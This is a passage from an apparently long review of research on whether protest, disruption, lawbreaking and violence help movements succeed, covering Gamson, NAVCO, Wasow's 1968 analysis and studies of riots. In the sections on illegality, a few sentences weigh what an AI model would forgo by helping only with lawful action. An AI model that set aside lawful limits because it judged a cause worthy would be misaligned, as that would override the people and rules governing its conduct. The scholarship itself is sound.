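Gamson replied in the *American Journal of Sociology* the same year. He later recalled, in Williams and colleagues, that Goldstone had attacked the book as unscientific for not using certain techniques of data analysis. Gamson answered that Goldstone was a technician who had lost sight of the theoretical argument and the historical cases. He acknowledged that this reply gave him a tactical advantage, writing that he had been defending "the less vulnerable flank". Gamson's complaint may be fair, but Goldstone could have missed the theoretical argument and still been right about the numbers.

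In 1981 John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross asked who controls whether a protest succeeds. They sorted the possible influences into the group itself, third parties who support or suppress it, and the situation. Using path analysis, which estimates how much each factor contributes directly and through other factors, they found that the group's own characteristics mattered most. They broadly agreed with Gamson, including on violence. But a group's beliefs and goals mattered more than its other characteristics, and it is a little odd to say that a group controls these. For example, a party founded to abolish private property would become a different party if it dropped that goal to improve its chances.

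Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof revisited the dispute in 1992. Because Gamson and Goldstone disagreed about the data as well as the method, Frey and his colleagues analysed three versions of the data: Gamson's original, one with Goldstone's changes and one with their own. They looked only at new advantages. Displacement goals and factions again stood out as obstacles to success, and Giugni, describing their results, does not include violence among the main influences. They accepted enough of Goldstone's argument to call for a model that "incorporates both strategy and structural constraints".

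The link between displacement goals and failure is the most secure finding in this literature, and Luders's idea of concession costs explains it well. An employer who recognises a union loses some money and control, but one whose opponents want to abolish employers would lose everything by conceding, so almost no amount of disruption will make conceding worthwhile. Displacement goals may also explain some of the failures among the passive victims, because a group that tries to destroy its opponents gives them a strong reason to attack.

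The finding on factions is harder to interpret because infighting can be either a cause or a result of a campaign's failure, and it is hard to tell which came first from a dataset with one record per group.

### Unions, neighbours and strikes

Statistical methods cannot fix some of the sample's weaknesses. The sociologist Morris Zelditch questioned whether the 53 groups were independent of one another, since one group's success may depend on what happened to another. This matters for judging radical tactics because Gamson's comparison cannot detect a radical flank effect in which fear of a radical group helps a moderate one succeed. If employers settled with a moderate union because they feared a violent one, the dataset would record a success for moderation and perhaps a failure for violence.

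Critics also objected that a large share of the groups were trade unions. A union can stop production, while reformers seeking a new law usually have nothing comparable to withhold. So the apparent advantage of disruptive groups may come partly from the leverage unions have.

Studies of strikes, the setting in which many of Gamson's groups operated, give conflicting evidence on his finding about violence. Philip Taft and Philip Ross studied violent labour disputes in the United States up to 1968 and concluded that violence was "almost always harmful to the union". David Snyder and William Kelly found that violent strikes in Italy between 1878 and 1903 succeeded less often than peaceful ones, while Edward Shorter and Charles Tilly found that violent strikes in France succeeded more often. Snyder and Kelly also found that a strike's own features, such as its size and length, explained its outcome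 better than the wider context did, which is closer to Gamson's view than to Goldstone's.

These studies are poor evidence that violence either helped or hurt American protest groups before 1945. The case for disruption in general is somewhat stronger, because in Steedly and Foley's analysis willingness to use sanctions still had some predictive power, while violence added little.

### Illegality in Gamson's data

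None of the results Giugni reviews sorts the 53 groups by whether they broke the law. Most of the groups that fought presumably broke it, but their record doesn't separate the effect of breaking the law from the effect of hurting people. A group that was a passive victim of violence may have been acting legally when it was attacked.

Strikes and boycotts are no easier to classify, because the law on both differed between states and changed a great deal over the sample's period, 1800 to 1945. A boycott that was lawful in one state could be a crime in Alabama after 1921. A strike could be lawful while workers picketed outside the factory and become trespass when they occupied it. Gamson's category of constraints covers all of these, so an advantage for groups that used constraints could come from lawful strikes, unlawful strikes or both.

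Groups that broke the law without violence would be the best evidence of what an AI would forgo by helping only with lawful action, but they are counted together with groups that obeyed the law. To separate them, a researcher would have to return to the histories and check each tactic against the law of its time and place. The resulting category might well be as small as the one for groups that fought, and recoding one or two groups would then change its success rate just as much.

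## Cross-national comparisons of nonviolent and violent campaigns

Gamson's sample had at most 13 groups that fought, too few to settle much about violence. Chenoweth and Stephan compared 323 campaigns, and their comparison has become the standard evidence that nonviolence works better. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) reported that nonviolent campaigns had succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Stephan and Chenoweth published a book with the same title in 2011, and activists and journalists still repeat the two-to-one ratio.

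### Building the dataset

The NAVCO dataset has one entry per campaign. To count as a campaign, people's actions must be visible, sustained and aimed at a political goal. Some campaigns are over within days and others go on for years, but Stephan and Chenoweth require all of them to have identifiable leaders, which rules out spontaneous riots. Each entry describes the campaign in its peak year, which is the year the most people took part or, if turnout is unknown, the year the campaign ended.

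Stephan and Chenoweth took their nonviolent campaigns from writing on nonviolent conflict and social movements, then asked experts to check the list and suggest additions. They took most of the violent campaigns from the Correlates of War, a database of conflicts that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. A war on that scale leaves a record whether the rebels win or lose, but a nonviolent campaign that police broke up in its first week may leave none. Stephan and Chenoweth call this their study's major limitation. But the war data also leave out armed groups whose members all went to prison before they had killed many people.

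The article gives no numerical threshold for the "significant amount of violence" that makes a campaign violent. It acknowledges that the labels simplify cases such as the African National Congress, which used both violent and nonviolent methods.

A campaign counts as a full success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Campaigns that won large concessions, such as limited autonomy, count as limited successes, and the rest count as failures. Campaigns still running in 2006 also count as failures, including the West Papuan resistance to Indonesia, which began in 1964. This probably lowers the success rate of violent campaigns more than that of nonviolent ones, since insurgencies can last for decades.

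The deadline for success differs between versions of the data. In *Selection from the NAVCO dataset v. 2.0*, success means winning within one year of the campaign's peak. A movement that peaked in 1986, ended in 1987 and won in 1988 would count as a success under the 2008 rule but not under this one.

### Participation and defections

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) attributes the success of nonviolent campaigns mainly to participation. Joining a strike or a march takes less training than joining a guerrilla band, and no willingness to kill, so more people do it. A large and varied crowd can disrupt more of daily life and is more likely to include people whom officials and soldiers know. Some officials and soldiers then stop supporting the government, which Chenoweth and Stephan call a loyalty shift. They call it a defection when security forces refuse orders on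 a large scale. Violent repression may backfire and speed up this process. The theory resembles Piven's interdependent power, except that the people who withdraw their cooperation include the state's own employees.

The 2008 data support parts of this. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to achieve full success rather than fail, after controlling for the level of democracy, foreign support and several other factors. Defections greatly improved a nonviolent campaign's chances. But the data neither confirm nor rule out the theory's claim that nonviolent methods make security forces more likely to defect. The estimated odds of defection were 1.5 times as high for nonviolent campaigns, though the difference was not statistically significant (95 per cent range about 0.9 to 2.6).

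The dataset has one entry per campaign, so it also cannot show whether security forces defected before or after the outcome was clear. They defected in 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones, but soldiers have good reason to abandon a government that is about to fall anyway. Stephan and Chenoweth accept that their design allows only tentative causal claims.

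They therefore added case studies of places where people had tried both methods. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, and by 1980 its army had crushed the armed resistance. The surviving commander, Xanana Gusmão, rebuilt the movement on a broader base, and from 1988 a secret network of young activists led nonviolent protests. In November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession in Dili and killed more than 200 people. A British filmmaker filmed the shooting, and the footage caused outrage abroad. In 1994, 29 demonstrators climbed into the grounds of the US embassy in Jakarta and stayed for twelve days. Almost 80 per cent of voters chose independence in a 1999 referendum.

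This comparison is better than most because the people and the opponent stayed the same, but the circumstances changed. Indonesia's dictator, Suharto, fell in 1998, and his successor wanted to be rid of East Timor, which was expensive and embarrassing to hold. The guerrillas also had not disbanded. Gusmão ordered them to stay in their camps during the violence that followed the independence vote.

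### Prospects and the choice of method

If campaigns choose their methods partly by their prospects, a raw comparison of success rates can make the better method look worse. Suppose 1,000 causes have chances of winning peacefully that are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. The 100 causes with a chance below 10 per cent turn to violence, which triples each one's chance, so on average they win 15 per cent of the time instead of 5. The other 900 stay nonviolent and win 55 per cent of the time. An observer comparing 55 with 15 would conclude that violence was a mistake, even though it produced ten extra victories.

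Chenoweth has replied that activists rarely know their prospects well enough to choose a method on that basis. They can't tell whether a government will ignore or attack them, and members of the same movement often disagree, so some fight and others march in the same circumstances. According to Chenoweth, no structural factor, including violent repression, systematically predicted which method people used.

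This is a fair point about governments, but organisers know more about their own supporters. They may have no idea what the army will do and still know whether ten people or ten thousand will come to a meeting. If organisers who expect a large turnout tend to choose nonviolence, the selection problem remains.

The book also tries to correct for selection with two-stage models. The first stage predicts each campaign's method from outside factors, called instruments, and the second relates the predicted method to success. As with using rain to study marches, this works only if the instruments affect success solely through the choice of method. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, points out that they include how democratic the target state was and a measure of its capabilities, both of which the book's main analysis treats as possible direct influences on success. These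 are poor instruments, since a powerful state is presumably harder to overthrow by any method.

Chenoweth's two defences are also hard to reconcile. The first stage depends on structural factors predicting which method people choose, so it fails if they don't.

### Reanalyses of the main result

Dworschak reran the book's eight main regressions and reproduced the estimates, but in three of them the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant. The book had printed three asterisks beside those results, the usual mark of high significance. According to a footnote, nonviolence and the number of participants were *jointly* significant, but this could be true even if only participation had an effect.

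In the three models that used all 323 campaigns and fewer controls, nonviolent campaigns had about three times the odds of success. The most detailed model that still favoured nonviolence could use only 134 campaigns, because information was missing for the rest:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nonviolent** | 29 | 21 | 58% |
| **Violent** | 23 | 61 | 27% |

With the controls included, nonviolence multiplied the odds of success by about 2.6 in this model, with a 95 per cent range from 0.9 to 7.4. Dworschak then tested what would happen if the data had missed some nonviolent failures. He took 28 real failures that the model had dropped, estimated their missing details statistically, and added a few at a time in thousands of simulations. Adding a single failure usually made the result statistically insignificant, even by the loosest common standard.

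The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq listed 13 South American campaigns that he thought NAVCO had overlooked. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth agreed that the first version of NAVCO had missed some campaigns but noted that Lehoucq might have used different criteria.

The single-failure result does little damage to the case for nonviolence. The original estimate only just met the standard, so almost any change could make it fall short, and one more failure lowers the nonviolent success rate in the table only from 58 to 57 per cent. Whether to control for the number of participants matters more. If nonviolent campaigns succeed because they draw more people, then comparing campaigns of equal size removes part of the effect the theory predicts. Dworschak recognises this. When he leaves participation out, the advantage of nonviolence grows and is less sensitive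 to missing failures, but it becomes vulnerable to unmeasured differences between campaigns, such as how popular each cause was at the start. The magazine Convergence also observes that the nonviolent advantage in these data depends on the size of the movement.

In April 2026, Chenoweth and Stephan updated their erratum and issued 13 pages of corrected tables. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, argue that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured civil resistance. They also found that modest changes to the models overturned the book's conclusions and that the two-stage estimates were unstable. In their view, the cross-national evidence gives no clear basis for claiming that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones.

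Neither reanalysis found that violence works better. For a movement choosing between violence and nonviolence, uncertainty about the size of nonviolence's advantage matters less than it seems, because violence does so much more harm. Onken and colleagues cite Algeria's war of independence, which is coded as a violent success in the NAVCO data. Its estimated death toll is in the hundreds of thousands, in a population of nine million.

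### Riots and armed flanks

A movement that mostly marches and goes on strike can count as nonviolent in NAVCO even if its supporters burn police stations. In 2018 the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley argued that this kind of unarmed violence was common in supposedly nonviolent campaigns, and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in undemocratic countries. The sociologist Benjamin Case has also argued that the nonviolent category includes a great deal of rioting.

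In his 2020 recoding, Anisin added a category for *reactive violence*, in which protesters fight back against state forces, alongside one for unarmed violence. By his count, strictly nonviolent campaigns did worse than Chenoweth and Stephan had claimed, and those with unarmed or reactive violence did better. He also added nineteenth-century campaigns and found many violent ones, most of which had succeeded, but no nonviolent ones.

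Onken and colleagues reply that the nineteenth century is a poor guide to the present. Rebels then could get rifles much like the army's, but later rebels could not counter machine guns and aircraft. Anisin also left out Hungary's nonviolent struggle for autonomy from Austria, which inspired Gandhi. They also object that Anisin assigned campaigns to his categories himself, while Chenoweth and Stephan used outside experts. His "unarmed" category, they add, includes the Philippine uprising of 1986, in which some people used homemade grenades.

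Onken and colleagues also object that Anisin never explains how unarmed violence would help a campaign win. It could do so by depriving police of stations and vehicles, which would make it harder for them to clear a square. But Onken and colleagues cite several studies in which riots or other protest violence reduced participation or made success less likely. Anisin's result may also partly reflect the size of the campaigns that had riots.

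Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, tested whether armed groups fighting alongside a nonviolent campaign affect its success, which is known as a radical flank effect. They found no positive effect across 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns. Campaigns with a simultaneous armed struggle had lower participation, and lower participation was associated with less success, so any overall effect was probably negative and indirect.

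Their case comparisons were more mixed. Armed flanks seemed to do clear harm in Burma in 1988 and in South Africa from 1952 to 1961. They both helped and hurt in the Philippines from 1983 to 1986 and in South Africa from 1983 to 1994, and both of those campaigns won. There is also a selection problem, because harsh repression can keep ordinary people at home and drive others to take up arms. Lower participation may then result from the repression rather than from the armed group.

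In a 2023 review of research on violence within nonviolent movements, Chenoweth concludes that organised armed violence appears to reduce a movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed collective violence are more ambiguous. This seems about right, so findings about guerrillas shouldn't be applied to stone-throwers, or vice versa.

### Declining success since 2001

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell after 2001. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) describes NAVCO 2.1, a newer version of the data with yearly records for 389 campaigns between 1945 and 2013. *Dilemma Actions Boost Nonviolent Campaign Success* (2022) puts the full success rate for nonviolent mass campaigns since the early twentieth century below 40 per cent, compared with 53 per cent in the original data. The Nonviolent Action Lab, a research group at Harvard's Ash Center, reports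 that about 90 per cent of movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated.

Chenoweth and Shay also found that incidental violence by protesters has become more common in nonviolent campaigns. This may not explain the decline in those campaigns' success, because both trends could have a common cause, such as governments that have learned to divide and provoke their opponents. The decline also doesn't show that armed struggle has become the better option. Armed campaigns may have become less successful too, and in the postwar data nonviolent campaigns drew far more participants and suffered far fewer deaths per head.

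### Lawbreaking and reform in a democracy

NAVCO compares nonviolent with violent campaigns, and both kinds usually broke the law. Stephan and Chenoweth place nonviolent struggle outside traditional political channels such as lobbying, electioneering and legislating. Convergence explains "maximalist" as meaning extralegal. Few governments permit protests meant to remove them. The demonstrators who climbed the embassy fence in Jakarta were presumably trespassing, though they hurt no one. The data don't record legality, so the exact share is unknown, but most of the successful nonviolent campaigns almost certainly broke laws in force at the time.

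The two-to-one ratio is therefore not evidence for staying within the law. An assistant that refused to help with anything illegal would have refused most of the successful nonviolent campaigns as well as the violent ones. The ratio also doesn't show that breaking the law helped campaigns succeed, because a dictatorship can outlaw any opposition that looks effective, which leaves hardly any lawful campaigns to compare with the rest.

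These results are also hard to apply to reform in a democracy. Stephan and Chenoweth left out major social and economic campaigns, including the US civil rights movement. Three Acres and Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims about the empirical success* (2025), which relays Case's criticisms, objects that this selection excludes reformist and cultural movements and so reveals little about most protest today. The objection is sound, because a government facing a maximalist campaign loses power or territory if it gives in, whereas a legislature that bans a pesticide or extends a benefit stays in office. Reformers can also vote, sue and lobby, and they don't need the army to change sides.

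The closest figures on legal channels come from countries where democracy is eroding. In Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy*, researchers who study authoritarian regimes put the chance of stopping the erosion at about 7.5 per cent when opponents rely only on litigation, legislation and voting, and at about 53 per cent when they add broad-based civil resistance. Some of that gap probably arises because broad movements form where a government is already unpopular. The protests, marches, boycotts and walkouts that the researchers count as civic mobilisation are also often legal in a democracy, so the comparison is between using institutions alone and adding civic mobilisation, whether or not anyone breaks the law.

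## How 1960s protests changed votes and racial attitudes

The US civil rights movement is one of the better cases for studying reform in a democracy, though Stephan and Chenoweth left it out of their data. Over a few years, black Americans protested over related grievances both peacefully and violently, and the same voters saw both kinds of protest. The political scientist Omar Wasow used this variation in *Agenda Seeding* (2020) to estimate how protests between 1960 and 1972 affected news coverage, Congress and presidential elections.

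Wasow set out to explain a change between two presidential elections. In 1964 Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, promised "law and order" and lost in a landslide to Lyndon Johnson, who championed civil rights. Four years later Richard Nixon won on much the same promise. Public concerns had changed a good deal by then. In polls, the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly. The share naming what Wasow calls "social control", which covers crime, riots and juvenile delinquency, was in single digits until the mid-to-late 1960s and reached about 41 per cent in August 1967.

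Many political scientists think politicians drive swings like these. Wasow argued that protesters can drive them too, through a process he calls *agenda seeding*, in which disruption gets a minority's concerns into newspapers written mainly for the majority. He predicted that reporters will write about rights if the protesters stay nonviolent, but about disorder if the protesters turn violent, even when the police are violent too.

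### What counted as violent

Wasow used two lists of black-led protests. The Dynamics of Collective Action dataset (DCA) draws on the *New York Times* and covers nonviolent and violent events. The sociologist Gregg Lee Carter's list covers only violent protests, from 1964 to 1971, each with at least 30 participants and detectable injury or property damage. Wasow added the 1971 uprising at Attica prison. More than 750 black-led protests turned violent over the period.

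Wasow calls a protest violent if the protesters initiated violence, and nonviolent if they did not, whatever the police or white bystanders did to them. For the DCA events, he scored police violence separately, with zero for routine policing, one for physical force, and two for guns, tear gas or other equipment. He acknowledges that the line between violent and nonviolent protest is not clear, since many events that ended in violence began fairly peacefully. Carter's definition, as Wasow gives it, depends on the harm done, regardless of who struck first. A march that police attacked and that ended with broken shop windows could therefore count as violent under Carter's definition.

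Neither list separates legal from illegal protest. Wasow notes that both nonviolent and violent protests often involved illegal acts. His nonviolent category includes the 1963 March on Washington, which was legal, and the lunch-counter sit-ins, for which police arrested students. His findings about nonviolent protest therefore cover lawful protest and nonviolent lawbreaking together.

### Headlines and speeches

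Wasow collected 274,950 front-page headlines from seven newspapers to track how protests affected the news. He left out the *New York Times* because the DCA data came from it. He also counted words such as "civil rights" and "riot" in about 400,000 pages of the Congressional Record.

He then ran *Granger causality tests*. Protests "Granger-cause" headlines if yesterday's protests and headlines together predict today's headlines better than yesterday's headlines alone. Nonviolent protests helped predict headlines, congressional speech and public concern about civil rights. Violent protests helped predict headlines and congressional speech about riots. They did not help predict public concern about social control, perhaps because the protests and the concern rose and fell too closely together for monthly polls to show which came first.

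Wasow also ran 18 tests where he expected no relationship, such as whether nonviolent protests forecast talk of riots, and found none in 17 of them. The relationships he did find elsewhere are therefore unlikely to be coincidence, but one series can forecast another without causing it. Organisers followed the congressional calendar, so an approaching bill could prompt both a march and the headlines that followed. Wasow also found relationships in the other direction, with speeches and news coverage forecasting other trends.

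To see how reporters described protests, Wasow randomly selected 500 events, 385 of them nonviolent, and found 3,213 newspaper articles about the sample. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles on nonviolent events, and "shot" was about three times as common in articles on violent ones. Articles still used the language of rights when police attacked peaceful protesters. Some of these differences reflect what happened more than how reporters framed it. An accurate report of a riot will contain the word "riot" whatever the reporter thinks of the rioters, and word counts can't separate accuracy from slant.

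### Votes in nearby counties

Wasow treated a county as exposed to protest if an event had taken place within 100 miles of it in the two years before a presidential election. He chose that distance to approximate the area in which local media might cover a protest. Events from the DCA data had to have at least 10 participants, and events from Carter's data had to have at least 10 arrests.

He then compared changes in the Democratic vote in exposed and unexposed counties over the elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. Comparing each county with itself controls for anything about it that stayed the same. Election returns don't record voters' race, so he limited many of the comparisons to counties that were at least 90 per cent white, where the overall vote is a fair guide to how white people voted.

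| Protest nearby | Method | Change in Democratic share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent, 1964–72 | Counties over time | About +1.6 points |
| Violent, 1964–72 | Counties over time | −2.2 to −5.4 points |
| Violent, April 1968 | Direct comparison of counties | −1.6 to −1.8 points |
| Violent, April 1968 | Rainfall | −5.6 to −7.9 points |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different ranges. It reports a gain of 1.6 to 2.5 per cent near nonviolent protests, and a shift of 1.5 to 7.9 per cent among white voters towards the Republicans caused by the violence of 1968. The second range is wide because it combines differing estimates from two methods.

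Comparing counties over time doesn't account for differences in how their votes were already changing. White suburbs near the big cities that had riots might have been leaving the Democrats anyway, for instance over housing or schools. Wasow tried to account for this by matching exposed counties to unexposed ones with similar populations, similar shares of black, foreign-born and urban residents, and the same position inside or outside the Deep South. The results changed little. But matching can't account for unmeasured trends, so he also used weather data.

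### Rain in April 1968

The assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968 set off 137 violent protests that month, about 95 per cent of them within a week. The timing had nothing to do with the coming election, and rain kept some people off the streets. Wasow used the rain in three steps:

1. He measured how much rain fell that week at weather stations within 50 miles of each county's centre.
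2. He used the rainfall to predict whether the county was within 100 miles of a violent protest.
3. He related this *predicted* exposure, in place of actual exposure, to the county's Democratic vote in November, controlling for its 1964 vote and other characteristics.

The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier invented example of rain and marches. If dry weather raised exposure by 20 percentage points and the Democratic share was 1 point lower in dry counties, the estimated effect of exposure would be a drop of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 points in the Democratic share.

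The division also magnifies mistakes. If dry weather had lowered the Democratic vote share by 0.2 points for a reason unrelated to the protests, only 0.8 points would be due to them, and the estimate would fall from 5 points to 4.

The method's first requirement is that rain reduced exposure to violent protest. It seems to have done so, since the usual test of an instrument's strength gave values between about 19 and 39, above the conventional minimum of 10.

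The method also assumes that wet and dry counties were otherwise alike. Rain on a given day is close to random only among places that are equally likely to get it. *Do political protests matter* (Madestam and colleagues, 2013), which used rain to study the conservative Tea Party's rallies, therefore treats rainfall as random only after controlling for the likelihood of rain. Wasow's listed controls don't include that likelihood, but he addresses this problem well. He repeated the analysis with rain from the first days of April, before King's death, and from 11 to 30 April, when few protests occurred. Rain in neither period had a statistically significant relationship with the November vote. If people in rainy places had favored the Democrats anyway, rain in those periods should have predicted their vote too.

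The hardest condition to satisfy is that rain affected votes *only* through violent protest. In *Rain, rain, go away*, the political scientist Jonathan Mellon challenges every study that uses weather in this way. He argues that researchers have used rain as an instrument for many different things, and that each of these is another route by which rain could affect the outcome another researcher is studying. The published version reviews 289 studies and lists 194 such routes, up from 137 in a draft discussed in the blog post *Piranhas in the rain* (2020). According to PoliSciData's *Weather Instruments Under Threat*, Mellon's sensitivity analysis suggests that these routes could overturn many published results.

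Most of the 194 are probably harmless here. For example, an experiment in *Weather, Risk, and Voting* links unpleasant weather to low moods and a dislike of risky candidates, but a bad mood in April is unlikely to last until November. The results for rain in other weeks also help somewhat to rule out routes such as damage to farmers' spring planting, because rain would still have affected planting after 11 April.

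The main concern is that rain may have affected votes in ways, besides preventing riots, that were possible only in the week after the assassination. Rain could have kept people away from peaceful memorial marches as well as riots, but Wasow couldn't test this because the DCA data contain only 18 nonviolent black-led protests from the following four weeks. Rain could also have made riots smaller without preventing them. His measure records only whether a county was near a violent protest, so the estimated effect of having a riot would wrongly include the effect of its size and be too large.

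The rainfall estimates may be too large. They are three to five times the size of estimates from directly comparing counties in the same month. Apoorva Lal and co-authors re-ran published instrumental-variable studies in political science and found that most had a gap in the same direction. Where the instrument came from nature or history rather than an experiment, the gap tended to be widest when the instrument was weak, which suggests that its assumptions had failed. But a gap could also arise even if the rainfall estimates are sound. They measure the effect only in counties whose exposure to riots depended on the weather, and riots may have mattered more there. The direct estimates could also be too low, if riots broke out near places that were otherwise becoming more Democratic.

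Every method yields an estimate that violence lost the Democrats votes, and this is probably right. A loss of around 2 points is more plausible than one of nearly 8.

### The simulated election

Nixon beat the Democrat Hubert Humphrey narrowly in 1968, so even a loss of 2 points could have decided the election. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the April violence. In each county that had been exposed to the violence, he moved votes from Nixon to Humphrey, with the size of the shift varying randomly around an average of 1.96 points. Humphrey won 7,519 of the simulations.

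Wasow got the simulation's 1.96 by averaging one estimate from the comparison over time and one from the direct comparison of counties, and considered it a reasonable lower bound. Because the simulation doesn't use the rainfall estimates, Mellon's objections to rain don't affect it, but it relies on the methods that are more exposed to the selection problem.

In the most common outcome, Humphrey gained Delaware, Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio and finished with 275 electoral votes, five more than he needed. He would still have won without Delaware's three votes. If Nixon had kept any of the other four states, neither man would have had a majority, because the segregationist George Wallace had carried the Deep South. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president.

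With a margin that small, the assumptions matter. In a county with 100,000 voters, moving 1.96 per cent from Nixon to Humphrey closes the gap between them by 3,920 votes. If the riots had instead pushed those voters to Wallace, returning them to Humphrey would close it by only 1,960. Wasow also took his figure from analyses of white voters but applied it to every exposed county, including cities where many voters were black and presumably reacted differently. And his scenario assumes that King was not killed, but King's survival would have changed American politics in more ways than by preventing riots.

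The 75 per cent chance of a Humphrey win therefore depends on the assumptions being right, and the true chance could be much lower. The violence may have cost Humphrey the presidency, but the estimate is too uncertain to conclude that it probably did.

### Blame, and the present day

A writer in Current Affairs (2020) accepted Wasow's findings but thought he had framed the issue badly and produced misleading scholarship. The complaint about framing has some merit, since a white voter in Ohio who chose Nixon because of a riot was responsible for that choice, and the riot followed a murder. But whether riots helped Nixon is a separate question from whether rioters were to blame for his election, and Wasow distinguishes the two. He writes that answering violent repression with violence "may be moral", but that his research suggests "it may not be strategic".

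Omar Wasow applied his findings to the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. In June 2020, he published a *Washington Post* article whose title, as listed by Critical Race Digital Studies, likens the protests first to 1968 and then to 1964. The political scientist Ryan Enos, whose study of the 1992 Los Angeles riot found a liberal shift on some local ballot measures, was more cautious. He told *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that racial attitudes had changed broadly since the 1960s, when racial tension was near its twentieth-century peak, and that the destruction then "dwarfed" anything recent.

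Wasow also allows that fewer violent protests might have had a different effect or none, and that his model may not fit right-wing movements or countries without elections and a free press. He used front pages to represent a news system in which a few papers and television networks reached most voters. People who now get their news from different outlets may see quite different coverage of the same protest.

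### White attitudes forty years later

Wasow's evidence ends in 1972. Mazumder (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes*, looked for longer-lasting effects in white people's responses to surveys from 2006 to 2011. He compared those living in counties where the *New York Times* had reported a civil rights protest between 1960 and 1965 with those living in other counties. White people in the protest counties were more likely to support affirmative action (by about 2 percentage points) and to identify as Democrats, and they expressed less racial resentment.

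Mazumder theorizes that protest changed local attitudes and that the change persisted. The initial change is plausible. Andrews, Beyerlein and Tucker Farnum, in *The legitimacy of protest*, argue that living near protest may have given white southerners a better view of the civil rights movement. Its persistence is harder to show, because many other things could have made counties differ over half a century.

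In *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites' racial attitudes?*, Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020) think Mazumder overlooked college education. Students were central to the movement, and graduates have more liberal views on race, so a university town could easily have had both sit-ins in 1960 and liberal white residents in 2010 without one causing the other. They calculate that a county with 100 students had a 6 per cent chance of a reported protest, compared with 62 per cent for an otherwise similar county with 25,000.

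Adding controls for the number of students and the share of graduates in 1960, along with several other characteristics, reduced the effect on views of affirmative action from 2.0 points to 1.1, which was no longer statistically significant. Protest had no significant effect in eight of the nine combinations of three attitudes and three measures of protest. The exception was that white people expressed less racial resentment in counties with more protest events, but that result disappeared when the researchers counted participants, which they consider the better measure.

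Mazumder had tried to rule out this kind of problem by calculating how strong an overlooked factor would have to be to undo his result on racial resentment. It would have to explain more than twice as much of the variation as predictors such as income and urbanisation. But the number of college students explained five times as much as his five main controls together, and the share of graduates explained more than eight times as much.

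They also criticise his measure of protest. By one recent estimate, the *New York Times* reports fewer than 5 per cent of protests. Of 64 southern counties that had sit-ins in the spring of 1960, the newspaper reported no civil rights protests in 20 over the same months. Mazumder's comparison group therefore includes many counties that did have protests. Random omissions would tend to hide a real effect, but the newspaper's coverage was unlikely to be random.

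The reanalysis leaves Mazumder's claim unproven but does not refute it. The reduced estimate for affirmative action has a 95 per cent range of about −0.3 to 2.5 points, which includes his original estimate of 2 points. Biggs and his co-authors found a positive effect in all 486 versions of their analysis, but it was never statistically significant. They say they share Mazumder's intuition that the movement powerfully influenced white attitudes.

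They dispute that the influence should be greatest near the protests. In the South, organisers often had little hope of persuading local white people. They meant to provoke violence that would shock people hundreds of miles away and force the federal government to act. If television pictures from Birmingham changed minds equally in counties with and without protests, a comparison between the two would show no effect.

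Wasow's county results have the same limitation. His estimates capture only the extra change in counties near the protests, but national news coverage could have affected voters across the country, with riots turning them against the Democrats and sit-ins winning the Democrats sympathy. The national effects of riots and nonviolent protest may therefore have been larger than his figures suggest.

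## What riots did to local policy, spending and neighbourhoods

Wasow's estimates suggest that riots reduced the Democratic vote in the 1968 presidential election, but people who lived where riots happened had more at stake than the election. A riot might bring them welfare payments and better schools, or more police, burned-out shops and lower house prices.

### Relief, policing or both

Piven and Cloward expected leaders facing disorder to offer concessions or resort to repression. American governments did a good deal of both after the riots of the 1960s.

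James Button's *Black Violence* (1978) examined how federal agencies responded to the riots of the 1960s. Spending on anti-poverty and urban programmes rose in cities that had had riots, mainly after the earlier ones. Towards the end of the decade, more of the new money went to law enforcement. Button thought violence was most likely to win help when officials had money to spend, when much of the public sympathised with the grievance, and when the disorder was serious enough to be noticed but did not threaten a general breakdown.

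Susan Welch's *The Impact of Urban Riots on Urban Expenditures* (1975) found that cities spent more on police and fire protection after riots. It found weaker evidence that social spending rose. This may be because most American cities ran their own police, while states and counties ran welfare, so a mayor could hire more officers but could not raise benefits.

The number of people receiving Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash benefit for poor families, more than tripled between 1960 and the early 1970s. In *Racial Insurgency, the State, and Welfare Expansion* (1981), Larry Isaac and William Kelly compared cities, examined national figures and concluded that riots had helped expand relief, though they did not set out to measure policing. Richard Fording compared states over time. In 1997 he found that black unrest raised the welfare rolls, but that the effect depended on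 whether black residents had access to the vote. In 2001 he reported that states had responded with imprisonment as well as relief.

The welfare results are plausible but uncertain. President Johnson's anti-poverty programmes were growing in the same years, and Supreme Court rulings in 1968 and 1969 made it harder for officials to turn applicants away. Those changes applied nationwide, so comparing states should remove some of their effect. But they probably added the most people to the welfare rolls in big cities where many eligible families had never claimed, and those cities were also the most likely to have a serious riot.

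### House values and population

Riots also did lasting economic damage. *The Economic Aftermath of the 1960s Riots in American Cities* (Collins and Margo, 2007) measured it through the value of owner-occupied homes. House prices are a useful measure because buyers pay for safety, nearby shops and jobs, and decent public services as well as the building.

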